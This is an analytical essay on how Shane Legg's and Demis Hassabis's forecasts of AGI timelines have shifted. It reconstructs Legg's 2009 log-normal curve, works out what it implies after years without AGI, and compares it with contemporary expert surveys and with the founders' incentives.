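| May 2026, Axios | Four years or even sooner | By May 2030 | "Could" |
| October 2026, Wall Street Journal | Two to three years | October 2028 to October 2029 | Expected |

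Hassabis says his definition of AGI has stayed the same throughout, but his wording has varied a little. In early 2024 he spoke of "AGI-like" systems, which could be much easier to build than AGI.

The wording of these nine entries varies too much in strength for them to be versions of one forecast. Someone could say "I wouldn't be surprised if it happened within ten years" while putting the chance at 20%. "Five to ten years" sounds like the range in which he thought AGI was most likely to arrive. Only the Davos entry gives a probability.

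### A window that moves with the calendar

From 2023 to 2025, the latest year in Hassabis's answers moved from 2033 to 2034 to 2035. It moved because he kept saying "a decade" or "ten years" as time passed, not because he had announced a delay.

"Five to ten years" is especially good at hiding this. Someone who says it every spring sounds perfectly consistent:

| Said in | Means |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 2028 to 2033 |
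| 2024 | 2029 to 2034 |
| 2025 | 2030 to 2035 |
| 2026 | 2031 to 2036 |

By the fourth year, the forecast window has moved three years later, so AGI is predicted to be no closer than it was in the first year. People have long joked about the same pattern in forecasts of fusion power.

Hassabis does seem to have relied on the phrase "five to ten years." 程 writes that for a long time his position was "rock steady" that AGI had not arrived and was at least five to ten years away. In TeamDay's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis with Axios' Mike Allen*, a summary of another interview, he again gives five to ten years, with the same high bar for what counts as AGI.

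Someone who thinks AGI depends on a discovery with about a 9% chance of coming each year can repeat the same forecast every year without being inconsistent, because their even-odds date is always about seven and a half years away. But they have no schedule, so they can't be on or off track. Hassabis, however, was already saying in early 2024 that DeepMind was on track, and a 20-year project that began in 2010 has six years left in 2024 and five in 2025. "Within the next decade" is compatible with that schedule but allows much more time.

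Hassabis's 50% estimate helps to reconcile the two. At Davos in January 2026 he gave even odds of AGI by the end of the decade, as he had a year earlier. If 2030 was his even-odds date in 2025, it was at the near end of "five to ten years", and the range covered the later half of his probability. On this reading, his median stayed at about 2030 from early 2025 until at least May 2026, and he tended to describe it cautiously. This is probably the best case for "Not really", and it's a decent one for those sixteen months or so.

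The public record doesn't show Hassabis committed to 2030 at any point from 2010 to 2023. In 2022 he put AGI "within the next decade or two", though a founder with a firm date of 2030 in mind could have said "within the next decade". He may have been speaking cautiously as the head of a Google laboratory, at a time when talk of imminent AGI still sounded eccentric, or he may have been less sure of the date.

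### How the date came forward in 2026

Reports of Hassabis's 2026 forecasts disagree partly because reporters converted the same date in different ways. For example, 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026) says that he narrowed the window to "three to five years", with an error of no more than a year, in a conversation at Stanford two months after the April interview. That phrase isn't in McDowell's transcript, where Hassabis says AGI is only a few years away, "maybe like 20, 30 plus or minus a year". The transcript was automated, and he plainly said "2030". The conversation also took place in May, in the same week as Google's developer conference, but Stanford didn't publish it until June 18.

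So he did not separately narrow his forecast in June. The mistake barely changes the predicted dates, because 2029 to 2031 is roughly three to five years from May 2026, but it counts one forecast as two and makes him appear to have revised it every couple of months.

Axios spoke to him around the same time and reported his forecast as four years or sooner. He still broadly expected AGI around 2030, but now saw 2029 as a possibility. He had told Stebbings five years seven weeks earlier, but most of the one-year difference is rounding, since both forecasts are for about 2030.

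Hassabis did shorten his forecast in October. "It's soon," he told Ben Cohen of the Wall Street Journal. "I'm updating nearer and nearer." According to Kanchwala, the Journal's profile gave his window from earlier in 2026 as three to five years and his new one as two to three. She adds that he had given longer windows at Davos and at a summit in India in February, so the exact path of his forecast is disputed. *Demis Hassabis Says AGI Arrives in 2 to 5 Years*, the AI Corner newsletter's summary of his interview with Semafor, gives a range that covers both windows.

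In May 2026, his forecast of three to five years meant May 2029 to May 2031. In October 2026, his forecast of two to three years meant October 2028 to October 2029. The earliest date moved seven months earlier and the latest moved nineteen months earlier, so the change was mostly that he dropped the later dates.

That leaves a window only one year wide. Shulman had thought even Legg's eighteen-year range was too narrow. Hassabis presumably didn't mean his range as a 90% interval, and people speak loosely to reporters. But in April he had put the odds at 50-50 that AGI needs breakthroughs nobody has made yet, and it is hard to see how anyone could predict the timing of such breakthroughs to within a year. At Stanford in May, he had also complained that some of his peers were "way too certain" in their pronouncements.

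Hassabis also did not suggest in October that all the missing pieces had been found. In InternetUA's *«Це вже скоро»: глава Google DeepMind змінив прогноз щодо появи загального ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian account of the profile, he still distinguishes AGI from today's models by its ability to think consistently and come up with original ideas.

### His reasons, and his motives

Hassabis gave his clearest reason in the spring, when he said that AI agents, which carry out tasks with tools instead of only answering questions, had started to be useful in people's work. He told the Stanford audience that several things he had thought "a bit further out" had already arrived. He told Axios that coding agents were making engineers much more productive, which he called "soft self-improvement", though the systems weren't yet getting better on their own. This is a sensible reason to shorten a forecast,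 because faster engineers can try more ideas, some of which might fill the gaps.

澎湃新闻 suggests that Hassabis based the October revision partly on progress at Isomorphic Labs, the Alphabet drug discovery company he also leads. Isomorphic raised $2.1 billion in May 2026 and was aiming to begin its first human trials by the end of the year. This is weak evidence about AGI, because Isomorphic builds on AlphaFold, a specialized system, and Legg told Patel in 2023 that projects like AlphaFold were "not really feeding into AGI".

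He has also been open about wanting to alarm people. He said in May that humanity was standing in the "foothills of the singularity", partly to make governments and economists take AGI more seriously, and admitted to Axios that the phrase was "a little bit provocative". This motive is more admirable than the commercial one, but it also favors earlier dates, because a warning works only if the event sounds close. Both motives are a reason to lean toward the later end of his ranges.

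Hassabis's job changed between the May and October statements. In August, as he and Pichai told staff, he stopped running Google DeepMind, and Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then its chief technology officer, took over daily operations. (Some reports in October, including 澎湃新闻's, still called Hassabis chief executive.) Hassabis wrote that AGI felt "close at hand" and that he wanted time to focus on the big picture. Giving up the running of a laboratory to prepare for AGI would be a large sacrifice, so the move may also be evidence that he believed AGI was near.

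But there are more ordinary explanations. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) describes a company in difficulty. Its next flagship model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, was months behind its planned June launch. Noam Shazeer, who helped lead the Gemini project, had gone to OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared the Nobel Prize with Hassabis, had gone to Anthropic. Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, was leaving on the same day. A reshuffle could easily have happened in those circumstances whatever Hassabis thought about AGI. It probably did change his incentives, since he no longer has to sell the next Gemini model himself, although he still works for the company that does.

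### The same date for different reasons

Even if Hassabis had forecast 2030 every year since 2010, his reasons would have had to change. At Stanford, he said that ideally the best scientists would have built AGI together in something like CERN, the European physics laboratory, checking each step before taking the next. AGI would then have arrived "maybe 10 years later". Chatbots prevented this by making the technology valuable, and companies have raced to build it ever since.

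Taken at face value, this puts AGI without the race at around 2040, so a 20-year forecast made in 2010 would be right only because of the race. Hassabis may have allowed for a race from the start, since he says he was already very worried about one ten or fifteen years ago. Or the original estimate may have been about ten years too early for the kind of project he had in mind, and tens of billions of dollars made up the difference. In that case, the date stayed the same because two errors cancelled out. "Maybe 10 years" was an offhand remark, however, so it is weak evidence for either explanation.

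For Hassabis, "Not really" is accurate only from early 2025 to May 2026, when he stayed close to 2030. His forecasts before that were vaguer and later, and since then he has moved to an earlier date and said so. The title of 程's article says that he has changed his tune on AGI, which is fair. He did nothing wrong by revising his forecast, given how much happened in AI in 2026, but his record can't be used as an example of a forecast that never needed revising.

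### What DeepMind has said as an organization

DeepMind's documents have given vaguer forecasts than either founder has. In April 2023, Hassabis told staff in *Announcing Google DeepMind* that AI, "and ultimately AGI", could drive one of the greatest transformations in history "in the coming years". A few weeks later, he told the Wall Street Journal's festival that human-level AI might be less than a decade away.

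Two years later, DeepMind came closer to giving a date. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025), which Legg co-wrote, says that the arrival of powerful AI is plausible by 2030 but that the timing is highly uncertain. The paper is mainly about a system at least as good as the top 1% of skilled adults across a wide range of tasks that don't require a body, which is a much higher bar than minimal AGI.

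"Plausible by 2030" is a planning assumption. A safety team should prepare for AGI to arrive early even if it thinks a later date is more likely. Someone could have signed the paper whether they put the chance of AGI by 2030 at 15% or 60%. The assumption shows that DeepMind took the founders' date seriously enough to plan around it, but it isn't an independent forecast.

The newest statement is bolder but gives no year. Constantin reports that the launch essay of the DeepMind Institute, which Legg, Hassabis and James Manyika direct, says that today's systems still fail at some basic tasks and that "we expect those gaps to be closed soon". The essay uses Hassabis's definition of AGI. But failures at basic tasks are what keep a system from being a minimal AGI, so "soon" fits Legg's date for that easier target at least as well as Hassabis's date for the harder one. Both men could therefore endorse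 the prediction without agreeing on when AGI will arrive. The institute says that its essays should not be read as Google's official view.

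## What the original forecast implies if AGI has not arrived by the end of 2026

On his blog, Legg forecast the arrival of AGI as a log-normal curve with a mode of 2025 and a mean of 2028. Those two figures determine a probability for every date, so we can calculate what the forecast implies if AGI has not arrived by the end of 2026 and use the result as a baseline for the founders' recent statements.

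### Rebuilding the curve

In a log-normal distribution, the logarithm of the waiting time follows an ordinary bell curve. Two numbers describe that bell curve: its center, μ, and its width, σ. Counting years from the start of 2010, the mode is 15 and the mean is 18, which gives two equations:

mode = exp(μ − σ²) = 15

mean = exp(μ + σ²/2) = 18

Dividing the second by the first removes μ and leaves exp(3σ²/2) = 18/15. So σ² = (2/3) × ln(18/15) ≈ 0.122, and σ ≈ 0.35. The median is exp(μ), or 15 × exp(0.122), which is about 16.9 years and falls in late 2026. The calculation gives a date around December 9, but the two years it uses are rounded, so the exact day is not reliable.

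The chance that AGI arrives within T years is Φ((ln T − μ)/σ), where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. For the end of 2029, T is 20, and (2.996 − 2.830)/0.349 is about 0.48. Just over 68% of a bell curve lies below that point. The same calculation gives the other dates:

| By the end of | Chance that AGI has arrived |
|---|---|
| 2017 | 2% |
| 2024 | 36% |
| 2026 | 50% |
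| 2027 | 57% |
| 2028 | 63% |
| 2029 | 68% |
| 2030 | 73% |
| 2035 | 89% |
| 2039 | 95% |

The curve does not at first seem to reproduce Legg's 90% range of 2018 to 2036. Cutting 5% of the probability from each end leaves mid-2019 to the start of 2040, which is wider than Legg's range and ends about four years later. Changing the starting year doesn't fix this. Counting from 2000, around the time Legg formed his view, widens the range to 2017–2042, and counting from 2015 gives 2021–2039, which is too late at both ends.

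But Legg may not have split the 10% outside his range evenly between earlier and later dates. *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* calls the range a "90% credibility region", which can mean the shortest range that holds 90% of the probability. On a lopsided curve, that range leaves more probability on one side than the other. For the curve that starts in 2010, it runs from early 2018 to mid-2037, which is close enough to Legg's range for rounding to explain the difference. That curve puts less than 2% of the probability before 2018 and about 9% after 2036.

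### Removing the years that have passed

The update works as it did for the builder's unfinished kitchen. If F(t) is the original chance of arrival by time t, and AGI has not come by time s, the updated chance is

(F(t) − F(s)) / (1 − F(s))

The original forecast gave a 50.4% chance of AGI by the end of 2026 and a 56.9% chance before 2028. If AGI has not arrived by the end of 2026, the chance that it arrives before 2028 is therefore (0.569 − 0.504)/(1 − 0.504), or about 13%.

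The new median, the date that splits the remaining probability in half, is around mid-2031. Seventeen years without AGI have therefore moved the median later by about four and a half years. Comparing Legg's mode of 2025 with the new median would overstate the delay as more than six years. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) criticizes several newspapers for making this mistake with the group's own forecasts.

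People find this kind of updating hard. *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* (Falk, Lipson and Konold, 1994) describes someone looking for a letter that has an 80% chance of being in a desk and is equally likely to be in any of its eight drawers. The chance that it is in the desk falls to 78% after one empty drawer, 67% after four and 33% after seven. The chance that it is in the next drawer rises from 10% at the start to 33% for the last drawer. The researchers gave this puzzle and a similar one about a late bus to 61 students, many of whom left the chance at 80% no matter how many drawers were empty.

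On Legg's curve, the chance of meeting any fixed deadline falls as years pass without AGI, but the chance of AGI arriving in the coming year rises, from about 5% at the start of 2020 to 12% at the start of 2026 and 13% a year later. So one can consistently think that AGI is now less likely to arrive by 2028 than it seemed in 2010, and that it is more likely to arrive in 2027 than it was in 2020.

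On Legg's curve, every year without AGI pushes the median later. This is consistent with the rule, repeated in *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023–2026* (2026), that people who update correctly shouldn't be able to predict which way they will update, because nobody knew in 2010 that those years would pass without AGI. The curve put the chance of AGI before 2028 at 57%. That figure had a 50.4% chance of rising to 100% because AGI had come by the end of 2026, and a 49.6% chance of falling to 13% because it hadn't. Weighted by their probabilities, the two outcomes average to the original 57%, so a forecaster can expect a delay if AGI fails to arrive without expecting one overall.

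### The founders' recent forecasts against the curve

Hassabis's statements from early 2026 are close to what the old curve implies by itself. In January he gave even odds of AGI by the end of the decade. With no AGI by the start of 2026, the curve gives 44% by the end of 2029 and 52% by the end of 2030. In April he told Stebbings there was "a very good chance" of AGI within five years, and the curve gives about 53%. Most people would probably take his phrase to mean more than that, perhaps 70% or 80%. To justify that range, he would need evidence that multiplies the curve's odds by somewhere between two and three and a half, which sixteen years of deep learning could plausibly provide.

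Kanchwala reports that in October Hassabis expected AGI in two to three years, which is sooner than the curve implies. If AGI has not arrived by late October, the curve gives a 25% chance that it arrives within two years and a 36% chance within three. Someone who thinks AGI is more likely than not within three years needs evidence that multiplies the odds by at least about two, and someone who is 80% sure needs a factor of about seven. The time that passed since April can't explain the change, because waiting without AGI makes the forecast later. Either Hassabis learned something between April and October that he took as good news, or he began to describe the same belief more boldly.

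The largest gap is between the curve and the 65% chance of AGI before 2028 that Digg attributes to Legg. A probability of 13% means odds of about 0.15 to 1, and 65% means odds of about 1.86 to 1. The second is roughly twelve times the first. (Counting from November 25, the date of the post, makes it eleven.)

### What evidence could do that

A twelvefold factor would require, for example, progress in 2026 that was 60% likely if AGI arrives in 2027 but only 5% likely if it arrives later.

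In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress and found that nearly everyone had expected too little. Superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical events, and the general public were furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. The leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic, and their six-month predictions tended to come true in six to 18 months. Todd's March 2025 article had argued for a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and its projections for the end of 2026 also turned out too slow.

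This is evidence against late dates, because someone who expected AGI in 2060 should have been more surprised by 2026 than Legg was. It is much weaker evidence for 2027 over 2029, or the reverse, because AI would probably look very impressive in 2026 in both cases. Even if the evidence ruled out every date after 2031, and the curve still described the relative chances of the remaining years, the chance of AGI before 2028 would rise only to 24%. For that chance to reach 65%, the evidence would have to rule out every date after about July 2028.

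General signs that AGI is close therefore can't justify 65%. Legg would need a more specific reason to expect it in 2027, such as a working method for continual learning that a lab has tested and plans to build into its next model. Because he works at DeepMind, he might see such a method before the public does. Outsiders can give his estimate some weight for that reason, but they can't check it.

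An easier definition of AGI would close only part of the gap. An easier target should be reached earlier, which can be represented by shifting the whole curve three years earlier. If that target had also not been reached by the end of 2026, the chance of reaching it in 2027 would be 15%, barely higher than without the shift. The chance for the coming year never exceeds about 18% on this curve, however long the wait. An easier definition helps a great deal only when someone can see that today's systems nearly meet it, and then most of the confidence comes from seeing how little is left. That may well be Legg's position on minimal AGI.

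### An unmoved date is an update

Legg's odds hardly changed between October 2023, when he told Patel there was a 50% chance of AGI by the end of 2028, and December 2025. Two years without AGI would otherwise have lowered them, and the curve shows how much favorable evidence he needed to offset that.

| If AGI had not arrived by | New median | Chance by the end of 2028 | Factor needed to make it 50% |
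|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2010 | Late 2026 | 63% | None |
| October 2023 | Early 2029 | 49% | 1.1 |
| December 2025 | Second half of 2030 | 35% | 1.9 |
| End of 2026 | Mid-2031 | 25% | 3.0 |

The second row is unexpectedly favorable to Legg. By October 2023, his old curve gave 49% by the end of 2028 with no other information, almost exactly the probability he gave Patel. He could have given the same answer by mechanically following his blog forecast for nearly fourteen years. That would mean he had roughly expected the rise of deep learning, which is how he describes it. If he was only repeating his 2011 answer, however, the match is luck.

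After 2023, Legg could no longer rely on the curve. Saying 50% in December 2025 requires evidence worth a factor of 1.9, and still saying it at the end of 2026 requires a factor of 3. Neither factor is outlandish given AI's progress in those years, but giving the same number in 2023 and 2025 implies that the speaker has become more optimistic about progress. Legg's unchanged 50% looks a little like the students' unchanged 80%, although Legg was watching AI improve while the students had only empty drawers to go on.

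AI 2027's lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, kept a more detailed record of his forecasts than Legg did. According to AI Futures Project, his median for AGI stayed at 2027 from December 2022 to January 2025, then slipped in several steps to December 2030 by January 2026. On Legg's curve, a year of waiting at that stage moves the median back by about nine months, but Kokotajlo's moved by around three and a half years in twelve months. Waiting therefore explains only a small part of the slip, and the rest came from bad news about progress. In November 2025 he wrote that things seemed to be going somewhat slower than in his scenario.

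*A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023–2026* collects repeated forecasts by the same people, and everyone in it who updated between January and April 2026, including Kokotajlo, moved to an earlier date. The comparison is rough because its author had to guess some of the ranges and the forecasters defined AGI differently. They were also reacting to the same few events, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the same number of independent judgements would be. Still, it suggests that Hassabis moved to an earlier date in 2026 partly in response to news others also saw, and not only because of his own incentives.

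### How far the result depends on the curve

Legg never published the formula for his forecast, so this reconstruction relies on two rounded years, 2025 and 2028, and his later remark that the shape was log-normal. If those years mean mid-year instead of the start of the year, the chance of AGI by the end of 2026 drops from 50% to 47%. The chance that AGI arrives in 2027, if it has not arrived before then, stays close to 13%.

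Other choices about the curve affect the results more. The next table shows the main results for a curve that starts in 2000 and for one drawn through the three dates Legg gave in his 2011 interview.

| Given no AGI at the time | Blog forecast, counted from 2010 | Blog forecast, counted from 2000 | 2011 interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within five years of April 2026 | 53% | 45% | 30% |
| Within three years of late October 2026 | 36% | 30% | 19% |
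| During 2027 | 13% | 11% | 7% |
| New median at the end of 2026 | Mid-2031 | Mid-2032 | Late 2036 |
| Factor needed for 65% before 2028 | 12 | 16 | 26 |

The interview forecast is much less favorable to Hassabis, even though its median of 2028 looked like the better match for "around 20 years". It puts a lot of probability in the 2030s and 2040s, so once the early years have passed without AGI, most of the remaining probability is there. Someone who cites the interview to show that the founders predicted 2028 to 2030 should accept that, without new evidence, the same forecast now points to 2036.

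Both of Legg's forecasts leave out the possibility that AGI never arrives. A log-normal curve adds up to 100% over all future dates, and his blog forecast also assumed no nuclear war or similar disaster. If there was a 10% chance in 2010 that AGI would never come, for whatever reason, that chance grows to 18% by the end of 2026, because each year without AGI makes it more likely that it never comes. The chance that AGI arrives in 2027 falls to 11%, and the median moves to late 2032. A commenter in *To what extent is your AGI timeline bimodal or otherwise* applies the same reasoning over a longer period, saying that someone who strongly expected AGI by a date that has passed without it should start to suspect that AGI is impossible, that it needs far more advanced technology than they thought, or that civilization has collapsed.

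Legg's forecast also differs from Davidson's semi-informative priors in how a year without AGI affects the chance of AGI in the next year. Davidson treats each such year as a failed attempt. Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* counts 65 of them from 1956, when researchers held the field's founding conference at Dartmouth College, to 2021. In that model, each failure lowers the chance that the next attempt will succeed, because it suggests that the problem is harder than people thought. On Legg's curve, the chance for the next year goes up. Davidson also considers a version that partly reconciles the two, in which an attempt is a 1% increase in the most computing power anyone has used to develop an AI system. A year in which that amount quadruples contains about 140 attempts, so the chance per year can rise even as the chance per attempt falls, as long as spending on computing power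 continues.

Davidson's framework, published by Open Philanthropy, is deliberately based only on the resources that went into AI research and the fact that nobody had built AGI by the end of 2020. Neither it nor the calculation from Legg's curve accounts for how good AI systems have become, so nobody should adopt the curve's 13% as their own estimate for 2027. Someone who has used the models of 2026 knows a lot that the curve leaves out, and will reasonably arrive at a higher estimate. How much higher depends mostly on how hard they think the missing abilities are to achieve.

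### If AGI has already arrived

Everything so far assumes that AGI has not arrived by the end of 2026. Someone who agrees with Greg Brockman that the AGI era began with GPT-6 Astra in September would have no reason to remove the past years from the curve. Legg's blog forecast gave a 48% probability that AGI would arrive by then. On that view, AGI came within about three months of his median, and Hassabis's "around 20 years" was more than three years too late.

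Someone who is unsure whether AGI has already arrived can combine the two cases. If they give a 20% chance that it has, and otherwise follow the curve, they should put the chance of AGI before 2028 at 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.13, or about 30%. That is more than double the 13%, and all of the difference comes from doubt about what "AGI" means. Legg can't justify his 65% this way, because he denies that Astra is an AGI.

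## How much credit the forecast deserves

If AGI arrives in 2028, the forecast Legg made nineteen years earlier will have been very close. How impressive that would be depends on what other people expected in 2009, and on whether there are good reasons to discount his record, given that he went on to help build the technology.

### Other forecasts of the time

| Who | When | Event | Central date |
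|---|---|---|---|
| 26 technology experts | Published 2006 | AI functionally equivalent to the human brain | Median 2085 |
| Kurzweil | From 1999 | A computer passes the Turing test | 2029 |
| 21 attendees of AGI-09 | 2009 | AI passes a Turing test | 50% by 2040 |
| Legg | December 2009 | Roughly human-level AGI | Mode 2025, mean 2028 |
| 60 attendees of AGI-11 | 2011 | AGI, however each person defined it | Nearly half chose "before 2030" |
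| Experts polled by Müller and Bostrom | 2012–2013 | High-level machine intelligence | 50% around 2040 to 2050 |

Kurzweil's date is the closest to Legg's. *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) quotes him calling it one of his "key (and consistent) predictions". Since Legg took his trends from Kurzweil, the two dates are little more than one forecast. Kurzweil gave a single year and no probabilities, so nobody can say how wrong he would be if a machine first passed the test in 2033.

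The best comparison comes from people who shared Legg's interest in AGI. In *How long until human-level AI?*, Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel (2011) surveyed 21 people who attended AGI-09, an AGI conference, and all but four were doing AI research. According to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* (2014), the median answers were a 10% chance that AI would pass a Turing test by 2020, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. AI Impacts, a group that studies such forecasts, suspects that people who attend AGI conferences are unusually optimistic about the timing, and Legg was about twelve years more optimistic than those surveyed.

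Two years later James Barrat, who was writing about the dangers of AI, and Ben Goertzel emailed two questions to people who had registered for AGI-11. Mills's *AGI-11 survey* reports that 60 people answered, out of more than 200 registrations. Nearly half expected AGI before 2030 and nearly 90% before 2100. These figures are shares of people rather than probabilities, and someone who thought AGI had a 40% chance of arriving before 2030 would probably have ticked a later box. Even so, almost thirty people in this small sample had roughly Legg's view.

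Outside that circle, his date looked extreme. The 26 technology experts, who had contributed to a book on converging technologies backed by the US National Science Foundation, gave a median nearly sixty years later than his. They also had a professional interest in the future, but they weren't chosen for believing in AGI. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, found a median between his date and theirs, with a 90% chance by 2075. So Legg's forecast was bold by the standards of AI research as a whole, but only moderately early among people who went to AGI conferences.

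### Why informed people disagreed

Carl Shulman argued in 2009 that such a narrow forecast window needed an explanation of why informed people disagreed, and these surveys strengthen his objection. Legg answered that the few people he knew who followed all the relevant fields agreed with him.

This is a kind of explanation, since it implies the others had looked at only part of the evidence. But one of Legg's criteria for choosing his peers was that they thought about "singularity type things", and people who do that mostly expect AGI fairly soon, so he was choosing them partly by their conclusion.

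Legg set aside Josh Tenenbaum, the dissenter Shulman had named, because cognitive science looked "shaky and speculative" to him and he thought the solid answers were coming from machine learning and neuroscience. When Shulman asked how much cognitive science he knew, Legg said not a lot. He turned out to be right that AI could advance without much help from cognitive science, but neuroscience didn't contribute a great deal either. Being right about the source of progress also doesn't justify being 90% sure of when AGI would arrive.

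The AGI-09 answers show how much the disagreement should have widened Legg's forecast. Legg left almost no probability after 2075, and the median respondent left 10%. Someone who trusted both equally would leave 5% after 2075, so their 90% interval, with 5% cut from each end, would run until 2075, while Legg's ended in 2036. He could have accepted Shulman's criticism in full and still kept 2025 as his most likely year.

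### Scoring one forecast against another

A scoring rule measures how accurate a probabilistic forecast was. The logarithmic rule takes the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what happened. For a date, it uses the probability density, which is the probability per year around that date. The difference between two forecasters' scores depends only on the ratio of their densities at that date.

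To score Legg against the AGI-09 attendees, we need a curve for each. Legg's is the one implied by his mode and mean. A log-normal curve starting in 2010, with a median of 30 years and a σ of 0.73, roughly fits the attendees' answers.

| AGI arrives at the start of | Legg's density, per year | AGI-09 density, per year | Legg's divided by AGI-09's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 6.3% | 2.4% | 2.6 |
| 2036 | 2.1% | 2.1% | 1.0 |
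| 2045 | 0.37% | 1.5% | 0.25 |

Someone who starts out undecided between the two forecasts would assign 72% probability to Legg's if AGI arrives at the start of 2028, and 20% if it arrives at the start of 2045. If it arrives around 2036, they would still be undecided. Legg concentrated his probability on earlier dates, so his forecast gains credit if AGI comes in the next few years, but loses more than that if it comes late.

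He is behind at the moment. His curve gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2026, and the AGI-09 curve gave its event 22%. If neither has happened by then, the wait favors the conference attendees by a factor of about 1.6, and the undecided observer should be down to 39% on Legg. An arrival in early 2028 would more than reverse this. (The 2.6 already includes the cost of the empty years, so nobody should subtract it again.)

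The fitted curve is crude. It reaches 10% in late 2021 and 90% in 2086, whereas the respondents gave 2020 and 2075. Spreading their probability evenly between the dates they gave avoids the curve and changes the ratios to about three and a third. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, describes the same difficulty in much larger surveys, where analysts have to choose a curve for each respondent and then a way to combine the curves.

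A more serious problem is that the two forecasts are about different events. AI Impacts thinks that the survey question referred to a test of ordinary social conversation. Respondents who asked which version of the Turing test counted were steered towards an hour-long one, because chatbots might game a five-minute one. That was shrewd, since in 2025 researchers in San Diego found that GPT-4.5 could pass a five-minute version. If passing such a conversational test is easier than achieving AGI, the respondents' dates for AGI would have been later than 2040. Legg would then gain more than the table shows if AGI arrived in 2028, and lose more if it arrived in 2045.

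Either way, the score would come from a single event. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organization RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out that the field has no resolved AGI forecasts to check anyone's calibration against. If one person gave a coin a 90% chance of landing heads, another gave it 35%, and it landed heads on a single flip, the result would favor the first person by about the same factor of 2.6. That is some evidence of skill, but luck could easily account for it.

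### AGI is always about twenty years away

Skeptics have long joked that AI is always 15 to 25 years away. Forecasters have a reason to choose that range, because it makes their work matter soon but protects them from embarrassment for most of their careers. Armstrong and Sotala looked for this pattern in 95 predictions of human-level AI made since 1950. Of the 62 they classed as expert, 21 put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the other 33. The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed without human-level AI arriving showed much the same pattern.

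Armstrong and Sotala also concluded that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from non-experts', but this part of the paper was wrong. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that the public data had no column for expertise. They had apparently misread a column that recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority. As a result, several people, including Kurzweil and Moravec, were counted as both experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction.

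Armstrong then redid the analysis with better groups, and the habit survived:

| Group | Share predicting AI 10 to 25 years ahead |
|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% |
| Futurists | 47% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% |
| Everyone else | 13% |
| All predictions | 36% |

The correction weakens the case for crediting Legg, because he belonged to the group most prone to predicting AGI in about twenty years. In 2009 his mean was about 19 years away. Someone who knew only that an AGI researcher had made a forecast would have guessed a similar figure, so the figure by itself carried little information. If a third of forecasters in every period say "about twenty years", then whenever AGI arrives, a third of those who made forecasts about two decades earlier will look prescient.

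Legg's best reply is that he did not keep moving the date. By his account, he chose 2025 in 1999 and published it in 2009. If he had always said "twenty years", his date would have been 2029 when he published and would be past 2040 now. He also made interim predictions. Armstrong and Sotala recommend judging forecasters by these, because feedback on AGI itself comes too late to learn from. Legg's interim record is mixed, since he narrowly missed on supercomputers and "proto-AGI" came later than he predicted, but most people in the database made no interim predictions that critics could check.

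Armstrong and Sotala also distinguish between progress by hard work, which people predict fairly well, and progress by insight, which they don't. A forecast that extrapolates computing power is sound only if its author can show that AGI needs no new insights, and Legg never showed this. Their example of an insight whose timing nobody could predict was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which they thought probably wasn't close because the problem had been open for so long. Claude helped to prove it fourteen years later. So large amounts of computing power can sometimes turn a problem of insight into one of hard work, which is roughly what Legg had been betting on. This doesn't support his date, though, because nobody had predicted when the proof would come either.

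The evidence also didn't support the Maes-Garreau law, which holds that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, in time to save them from death. Only 12 of the 55 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala could check fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

### Whom people remember

If thirty people each pick a year at random from 2016 to 2075, there is about a 93% chance that at least one of them lands within two years of the right answer. Journalists will later write about whoever came close and not about the rest.

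Under Legg's 2009 post, a commenter named Tim Tyler pointed to his own estimate from October 2008 and wrote that "we appear to agree to the year". Hardly anyone quotes Tyler, but if AGI arrives in 2028, he and the AGI-11 attendees who chose "before 2030" could claim much of the same credit as Legg. Moravec's forecast of 2010, which he reached by similar reasoning, will still have been wrong.

But people listen to Legg because he co-founded DeepMind, not because his date came true, which it hasn't yet. The comparison with Tyler suggests that his career explains most of the attention. Selecting a forecaster for his career biases the record much less than selecting him for being right, and it would be a serious problem only if many AI founders had published dated forecasts and the rest had been forgotten. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, observes that most famous people in AI don't make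 specific predictions or don't update the ones they make. The sensible discount is to treat Legg as one of a few dozen people who said much the same thing around 2010, and to ask whether their shared view did better than the alternatives. So far it has done well on how fast AI would improve, but it's too early to judge the date.

### What Legg stood to gain

Leaders of AI companies benefit when investors, recruits and governments think AGI is close. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes The Economist's suspicion that companies make some of their boldest claims with "at least one eye on marketing". Sarma and colleagues want forecasting institutions to be independent of the organizations whose future they predict. Legg and Hassabis have not had that independence since they co-founded DeepMind in 2010.

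The 2009 forecast is different because the incentives then mostly discouraged such predictions. Legg wrote under his post that most of the AGI researchers he knew avoided the term in their papers "for fear of being labelled a crank". As a postdoctoral researcher, he took a small professional risk by publishing 2025 as his most likely year for AGI. He wasn't disinterested, since he had gone back to university because of the forecast and would have found it painful to give up. But that was ordinary stubbornness about an idea, and he had no product to sell.

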